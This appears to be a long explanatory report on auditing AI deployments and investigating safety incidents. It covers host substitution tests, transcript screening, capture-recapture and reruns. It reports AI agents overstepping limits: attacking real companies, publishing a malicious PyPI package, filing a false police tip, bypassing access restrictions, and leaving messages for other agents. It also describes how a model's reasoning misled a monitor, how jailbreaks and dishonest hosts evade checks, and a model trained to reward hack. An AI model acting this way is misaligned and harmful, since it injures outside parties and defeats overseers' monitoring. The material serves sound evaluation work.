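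Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and releasing changes to small groups first, but these checks missed the problem. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

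The postmortem covers answer quality and gives no figures for refusals or jailbreaks, but the same pattern could easily mislead a safety test. Suppose a flaw appeared only on the misconfigured servers and affected half of the requests they received. Sonnet 4's failure rate would have risen from 0.4% in early August to 8% in the worst hour, with no change in the model's name or weights.

An evaluator who sent 300 independent requests in early August would have had a 9% chance of never reaching an affected server. That chance could have been much higher if the requests were grouped into conversations, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. With 10 conversations of 30 messages, each staying on one server, it would have been 92%. Sticky routing can also produce a cluster of failures that makes a rare fault look common.

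The evaluator should therefore start a new conversation for each run, unless the test requires several turns, and spread the runs over different hours and days. Using more than one account also helps, because a host testing a new version may show it to only some accounts. A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect a large share of users. During the first fault, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

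### Different hosts, same weights

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so the number of possible faults grows with the number of hosts. Moonshot AI learned this after users reported odd benchmark scores for its Kimi models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from using the wrong settings for choosing tokens. Moonshot then found that its own service and another company's scored very differently on one benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread.

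Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures one kind of difference between hosts by sending each the same prompts and checking when the model calls an outside tool and whether the call has the right format. In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, the model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its Turbo service and 1,703 on the hosting company Fireworks. If the requests were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 120 calls, so the gap of 255 between Moonshot's standard service and Fireworks probably has another cause, which the counts alone can't identify.

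Moonshot has since added tests for other faults. One uses mathematics problems with long answers, because damage from quantisation can build up over a long reply but not show in a short one. An evaluator who checks only whether a model's first sentence is a refusal could miss the same kind of damage.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Moonshot knows how its model should behave and can compare each host with its own service. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a more general test that needs only text from the two endpoints being compared.

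The evaluator chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten replies to each from both endpoints, at the same settings. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the evaluator counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average matches within endpoint A) + (average matches within endpoint B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B).

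If both endpoints serve the same model, replies from different endpoints should match about as often as replies from the same one, and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same endpoint match in 12 positions on average, while replies from different endpoints match in 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

To test whether chance could explain a value of 6, the evaluator pools the replies, randomly divides them into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value of 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the endpoints differ.

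In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking, which alters word choices so that software can later recognise the text. It also detected a small amount of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts. It was worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues compared replies from different models character by character, the test always detected a swap, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. An evaluator studying a model family will often need to tell such closely related models apart.

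Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven failed, giving outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The choice of prompts affected the result. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B passed with passages from Wikipedia but failed with both coding and chat prompts. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and states that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

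For a closed model, the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to commercial models. In its test, one provider's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The audit also used prompts from two jailbreak benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

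The same test can detect silent updates if the evaluator has an earlier sample. On the day someone reports the flaw, the evaluator in the example should collect ten replies to each of 25 ordinary prompts from all three hosts. If the failure rate on one host later drops, comparing new replies with the saved ones may show whether the host has changed something.

Two endpoints can produce different text without differing in safety. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance between two endpoints' outputs and the gap in their coding accuracy. The evaluator therefore also has to compare failure rates. That comparison is less sensitive because it reduces each reply to a pass or a failure. With 300 runs on each endpoint, a difference between failure rates of 10% and 15% could still be due to chance.

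### Allowing for honest differences

The test by Gao and colleagues can flag a host that serves the right model with unusual settings. Hosts choose their own default temperatures, limit which tokens the model can pick, discourage repetition and add system prompts, often without documenting these settings. Mei and colleagues therefore compare an endpoint with 16 to 19 legitimate ways of serving the model and flag it only if none of them explains the results.

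Their method requires the model's weights but only one reply per prompt. The evaluator runs the claimed model on each reply and calculates how surprising each token is, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The score for the whole reply is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, *H*ₜ is the amount of surprise the model would produce on average at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. A typical reply from the claimed model scores near zero. A reply from a different model may contain several tokens that the claimed model would rarely choose, which raises the score.

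A high temperature or an added system prompt tends to shift all the scores together. The method adjusts for this by finding the single temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count is higher than legitimate settings would normally produce. In the main tests, the limit on this count was between five and eight replies out of 200.

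Mei and colleagues tested for hosts that secretly send a tenth of requests to another model. With 200 requests, their method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. With the same allowance for honest variation, adapted versions of two other tests, one by Gao and colleagues and a later one based on ranking replies, never detected it. Mei and colleagues designed this comparison themselves, so an independent one would be more convincing.

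Close relatives are again the hardest to detect. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the method detected it at most 7% of the time in long replies at default settings. Replacing a quarter of the replies and doubling the number of requests did not improve detection.

Substituting another model for even a small share of requests can greatly change an endpoint's failure rate. Suppose the flagship fails 1% of the time and the substitute fails 50% of the time. If the host sends 10% of requests to the substitute, the endpoint's failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. About 85% of the failures would come from a model the evaluator didn't know was in use, and retraining the flagship would not fix them.

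A flagged endpoint may still be running the right weights. One host in the study openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The evaluator should rule out differences the host has disclosed before accusing it of substituting another model.

### How a host can pass the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how a dishonest host could avoid detection. The simplest option is to serve a quantised copy. Software trained to recognise a model's style could not tell 8-bit copies from the originals, scoring about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because the answer usually gives only the model's family and developer, and a system prompt can make it false.

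A host can also send only some requests to a different model. When 20% of requests went to a quantised copy, the test by Gao and colleagues detected the change no more often than it would flag an unchanged model. A more careful host could watch for known benchmark questions or repeated prompts and answer those with the genuine model. The evaluator can make this harder by writing new prompts that resemble ordinary requests and using each one only once, but the original version of the test relies on repeating prompts.

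Comparing exact outputs does not work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts, with the software set to always pick the most likely token, and the replies never exactly matched those from a local copy. Token probabilities are a much better guide, because even quantisation changes them noticeably. But some hosts don't reveal them, and differences in hardware and software also shift them slightly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services return, since customers often have no deeper access.

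The strongest option that Cai and colleagues consider is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove which software and weights it is running. In their test, using one reduced the amount of text a server could produce by about 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 together. The host has to agree to use it, so evaluators can't impose it.

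These limits matter less when the host isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's faults were accidents, and the wrong settings behind many of the odd Kimi scores probably were too. For accidental differences, repeating tests at different times is likely to be more useful than a more elaborate defence against cheating.

### Does quantisation change safety?

Quantisation is a common hidden difference between deployments and a common reason to create a new variant. There is good evidence that it changes a model's outputs, but much less on whether it makes the model easier to jailbreak.

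Most of the host audits measure text or capability. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit copies and found that scores on a broad knowledge test differed by less than half a point. Results on harder tests were less consistent. Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while some other models' scores barely changed. These results don't show whether the copies refuse the same requests as the originals.

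Mei and colleagues included eight endpoints with 4-bit weights, a more severe form of quantisation. All eight usually passed when replies were short. When replies were longer, the three endpoints serving Qwen still passed, but the method flagged the five serving Gemma in 2% to 53% of tests. Quantisation may not be the cause, because four of those five also appeared to ignore the temperature setting. The method flagged the fifth in 13.5% of tests.

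The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from Tan and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuned copies, in which quantisation changed an attack's success rate by at most six percentage points. That suggests a small average effect, but the experiments used older models and one attack method. A six-point change could also matter for a model that rarely fails.

An evaluator can measure the effect by running the same prompts on the original and the quantised copy, with the same settings and filters. Suppose 18 out of 300 prompts make only the copy fail and 6 make only the original fail. The copy's failure rate is then 4 percentage points higher (12/300). If both versions had the same failure rate on each prompt, each of the 24 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be fairly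 confident that the copy is worse.

Two versions of a model can have the same failure rate but fail on different prompts. For example, 18 prompts might make only the quantised copy fail while another 18 make only the original fail. Some of those differences would be due to chance, so the evaluator should run each of the 36 prompts another ten times on both versions. If a few prompts consistently make the copy fail but never the original, quantisation has probably introduced a specific weakness.

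### What to record

Someone who repeats a test needs to know exactly which deployment the evaluator used. Maple and colleagues record model identifiers, settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates, along with any departures from the common configuration. For a follow-up after a flaw, a useful record contains:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model name and version, plus a checksum of the weights if available | One name can cover several sets of weights |
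| Host, platform, region and account | Faults and trial versions may affect only some of them |
| Date and time of each run, and which runs shared a conversation | Routing can change by the hour and persist within a conversation |
| Temperature, length limit and other settings, with any check that they took effect | Some hosts ignore the customer's settings |
| Full system prompt and the version of the chat template | Both change the text that the model receives |
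| Version of each filter, and whether it was on or off | A block by a filter is different from a refusal by the model |
| Tools and internet access | The model may fail only when it can use them |
| Every prompt and unedited reply, including error messages | Another evaluator can grade them again |
| The judge's version, instructions and thresholds | A change of judge can look like a change in the model |

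The chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, is easy to overlook. Two evaluators could download the same weights and get different results because one has an old template. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends using only copies of Kimi K2 with templates from after a particular update, because earlier ones are less compatible with vLLM.

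The evaluator may not know every item in the record, especially on a closed service. Writing "unknown" beside the filter version is better than leaving it out, because a later reader might assume that the filters were off. The full record doesn't have to be public. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts and the models' replies confidential to avoid making the jailbreaks easier to copy, but let authorised reviewers examine them to check the results.

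## How are past records searched after an incident?

A developer or host that has kept records of earlier runs can search them when someone finds a flaw. The search may show whether the flaw occurred before, in which models, and how often. In the example, the evaluator could ask the flagship's three hosts to search their logs for the tester's jailbreak. If one host finds it in conversations from two months ago, other people were using it before the tester reported it.

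A search of past records is a retrospective sample. Its sampling frame is a list of transcripts, each recording a run's prompts, replies and actions, and often the model's reasoning. The search needs no new runs, and it covers what models did when nobody was looking for the flaw. But the evaluator can't choose what the records contain, so if nobody gave a model a certain kind of task, its transcripts can't show how it would have behaved.

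A search can miss a real case because the list leaves out the transcript, the screen doesn't flag it, or a reviewer reads it and judges it harmless. Each has a different remedy, so the evaluator needs to know which one happened.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic responded by searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs.

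All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error in the environment of an outside evaluation company, Irregular, had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data |
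| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which 15 outside systems then ran |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without the search the incidents might never have been discovered.

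Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a useful failure rate. An incident could happen only if a connection was open, and in most of the six runs the model had also failed to reach or solve its intended target. The rate could be far higher among runs that met both conditions.

The six runs also provide less information than six independent runs would, because four of them repeated one exercise and attacked the same company. During the attack, Opus 4.7 came across user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

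### The transcripts that the search left out

Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the July search so that it could finish quickly. In August, its staff began assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, this set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's machine in January 2026. The model had tried and failed to abandon an exercise that had become impossible.

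This was an error in the sampling frame. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the January incident, because it wasn't among them. As of July, the earliest known incident dated from April, and three models were known to be involved. The January incident, the fourth found, added another model and moved the start back by about three months.

An evaluator can check whether a list of transcripts is complete by comparing it with a separate record of what ran, such as bills for computing time. If the bills show 150,000 runs and the list has 141,000 transcripts, the evaluator should look for the missing 9,000 before rereading the others. Involving an outside reviewer can also help, because someone has to account for the records before handing them over. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents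 and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

### Screening 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks.

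Anthropic had more transcripts than any team could read, so it used two-stage screening. An inexpensive scan checked every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts more carefully and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

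A case is found only if both stages flag it, so their detection rates multiply. If the scan flags 95% of real cases and the review recognises 90% of those, together they find 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The scan should err towards flagging too much, because the review covers only what the scan flags. The review has to be more selective, because wrongly flagging even 0.1% of 9.2 million transcripts would give people 9,200 false alarms to read.

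Anthropic's scan sensibly looked for a condition the harm required. A model can't attack an outside company without a connection, and addresses are much easier to find in text than bad intentions. The scan could still miss a run if the saved transcript omitted the address.

The review by Claude is harder to trust, because a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested this on a different system, a monitor that checks transcripts of its internal AI agents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

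Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. That also depends on how many flags trigger a review. The run had nearly 1,900 actions, so 1% would be about 19. A rule that sent every run with at least one flag for review would have caught it, but would presumably have sent a great many harmless runs too.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would cause other misses. In the internal research model's run, the harm wasn't obvious from the actions alone, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't described the harm. An evaluator could have the reviewer read each transcript with and without the reasoning, and follow up if either reading raises a concern.

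### Planting known cases

An evaluator can estimate how many cases a screen misses by planting known cases among the records and counting how many it flags. Suppose the evaluator plants 100 cases and the screen flags 90. Its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 95%. If the screen also finds 18 real cases, the best estimate of the true total is 18 / 0.9, or 20.

Anthropic had a small test of this kind in the four known incidents, and its larger scan found all four. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a screen that catches only 47% of cases would find four out of four about 5% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than most, because earlier searches had already found them and the people who set up the larger scan knew what they looked like.

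The planted cases should therefore come from someone who didn't build the screen. They should include runs in which the model gives an innocent explanation for its actions, because those are the ones Anthropic's monitor missed.

### Reading a random sample of what the screen rejected

Planted cases can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant. The evaluator can look for such failures by reading a random sample of the unflagged records. This works well for common flaws, but finding rare ones takes a very large sample.

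Anthropic's scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If someone read a random sample of 100,000 of them and found no cases, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the rate of 3 in 100,000, or about 14,000 cases among the 472 million.

| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Missed cases that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 141,000 |
| 100,000 | About 14,000 |
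| 1 million | About 1,400 |
| 10 million | About 140 |
| 100 million | About 12 |

If the scan had missed ten cases, the evaluator would need to read about 122 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. These figures also assume that the reader recognises every case. If the reader recognises only 80% of them, the figure of 14,000 rises to nearly 18,000.

A random check is more useful in a small stratum where cases are more likely. Suppose 200,000 of the unflagged transcripts come from cybersecurity exercises. If an evaluator read 20,000 of those at random and found no cases, the upper bound on missed cases in that stratum would be below 30. The evaluator would have to accept a much weaker bound for the other transcripts.

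Routine spot checks had not exposed the problem because they could easily miss the few runs involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a random 1% sample would have missed all seven 93% of the time.

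### Comparing two independent searches

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a new catch have marks. An evaluator can do the same with two searches of the same records. If one finds *a* cases, the other finds *b*, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose a search of network logs finds 30 cases, an AI review of the transcripts finds 24, and 18 appear in both. The AI review therefore found 60% of the cases that the log search found. If its 24 cases are also 60% of all cases, the total is 40. The two searches together found 36 different cases, so about four would remain undiscovered.

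The method assumes that a case found in one search is no more or less likely to turn up in the other. In practice, some cases are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 60 cases, and each search finds 80% of the 30 obvious ones and 10% of the 30 subtle ones. Each search then finds 27 cases, with 19 or 20 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 37, so the evaluator would wrongly believe that very few were left.

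Every case must also have had a chance of turning up in both searches. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its large scan found the same three plus one more, so the formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. This estimate is almost no evidence of how many others there might be, because the January incident was outside the July search's frame and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the large scan began.

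Two reviewers built on related models are a poor choice, because they are likely to overlook the same transcripts. Tools that rely on different evidence are better. Anthropic also tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions before they run, on the three July incidents. Its weak spot was different from the transcript monitor's:

| Incident | Transcript monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
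|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have caught it, but only because the model described the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

Using both tools would find more cases than using either one alone. But tools that tend to miss different cases find few of the same ones, so the capture–recapture estimate of the total would be too high. If there are only a handful of cases, the evaluator should treat the estimate as a rough warning that the search may have missed some.

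### Deciding what counts as a case

A search that finds no problems covers only the kind of behaviour it was looking for. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, under instructions that didn't forbid submitting forms. The police say their system marked the tip as spam and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, nearly three weeks after reporting the results of the large scan.

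The scan found nothing else as serious as the four intrusions. The tip doesn't contradict that result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious. The police department called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. Someone who had read only the scan's result could easily have assumed there was nothing else to report.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. One case that Search Engine Journal describes came from a company researcher's everyday use of Mythos 5, so a search limited to evaluations would have missed it.

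Before searching, the evaluator should write down what counts as a case and how serious it has to be. Less serious cases are usually worth recording too, because they are more common and so better for estimating rates, and because a model that ignores small restrictions may also ignore important ones.

### UK AISI's search of 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far fewer records to search. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise using automated scans and expert reading.

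Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

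If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and under 1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that took such actions in a quarter of its runs would have about a 7.5% chance of taking none in nine runs, so the results don't show that any of the five is free of the problem.

The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The count of 17 actions therefore overstates the evidence against Mythos 5, and even the nine runs may amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence.

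In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's July search found intrusions in 0.004%. Most of that gap probably comes from what each searched. AISI reviewed a single exercise in which it already knew something had gone wrong, and counted attempts as well as successes. Anthropic searched a wide range of evaluations for successful intrusions.

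AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. In a post about its security, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Readers would need to know how many runs the scan covered and how reliably it detects real cases to put an upper bound on how often such hacking occurred.

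### Rerunning a transcript with another model

Old transcripts show only what the models in them did. An evaluator can test whether a related model would have taken the same harmful action by cutting a transcript just before that action and having the related model continue from there.

Anthropic did this for the three July incidents. The table shows approximately how often each model declined to take the next harmful step.

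| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, committing to the PyPI plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model, turning to its target's neighbours | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, discovering the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The newer models generally did better, but no single transcript would have been enough to judge them. Opus 5 looks perfectly safe on one transcript and almost completely unsafe on another.

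The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models in the incidents. Anthropic tested nine models, and on every transcript the model that had produced it came last or tied for last. This could be partly selection bias, because Anthropic chose points where that model had gone wrong. A fairer ranking would include points from other models' failures and from runs that went well.

Each rerun in the table also lasted only one turn and began with a long history of another model's actions, which can influence what the tested model does next. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before the model's next turn, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

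Reruns can also show whether the original outcome was typical. In July, Anthropic had noted that the internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop on its own, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic reran that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome now looks lucky.

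A 5.5% chance of stopping could still matter over a long run. If the model had another independent chance of that size every ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within about 130 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

### Changing one detail to find the cause

An evaluator can also edit a transcript before rerunning it, to learn what the behaviour depends on. With the transcript unchanged, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but had wrongly assumed that it had permission.

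Mythos 5 responded differently. At one point in its transcript, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it described the internet as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told plainly that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

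Based on these results, the evaluator should vary what the prompt says about permission when testing models related to Opus 4.7. For models related to Mythos 5, clearer signs that a system is real may not be enough, so the evaluator should test how the model acts rather than rely on its stated beliefs.

### Building a simulated version

A simulation lets each model act from the beginning. Anthropic used an AI auditor to create exercises that resembled the incidents. They had a simulated internet and could not be solved within the stated limits. Anthropic also simulated programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in.

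| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outside system. Anthropic reports a sample of 150 runs. If that means 150 for each model, the 95% margins of error for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are between six and eight percentage points. Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in the capture-the-flag exercise, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

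Anthropic's newest models improved on Mythos 5, as the company emphasises, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had higher rates of severe harm than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of all. Mythos 5 may have been more an unusually bad model than part of a steady trend. The ranking was different in the sandbox test, where Sonnet 4.6 did worst.

These percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. They are not estimates of how often the models would cause harm in use, and nobody knows how often users set tasks that are both impossible and unclear about what is allowed.

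A more fundamental problem is that the models often recognised the simulation. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only when they said the environment was a simulation, and they were right. A model that attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake is less worrying than one that would attack a real company, and the test can't reliably distinguish the two. But Mythos 5 also said that the real internet was a simulation, so a model's stated beliefs are not much of a safeguard.

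Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight models in the table carried it out. This can mean that the models are safe or that the simulation could never have produced a failure. To tell which, an evaluator needs to test a model that is likely to fail. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack, which attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of its runs.

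## What must a retest show before a fix is accepted?

In June 2026, a decision about whether a fix had worked kept one of the world's most capable AI models offline for more than two weeks. Neither the developer nor the government published the sample sizes behind that decision.

### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. Reuters quotes a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had the government's approval to release it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

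Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

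On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's reasons are only partly on record. Reuters saw the letter and reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this risk as one of the order's two legal grounds. The other is a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports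 that Bloomberg also saw the letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it. On the day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony, which included no test results.

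Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter on 26 June let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government could control who used it.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported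 technique in over 99% of cases.

### What the comparison models showed

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to older and rival models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If those results are right, attackers could have obtained the outputs in Amazon's report elsewhere, without the jailbreak. That is a good argument that those outputs weren't very dangerous, and it is the core of Anthropic's objection to the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

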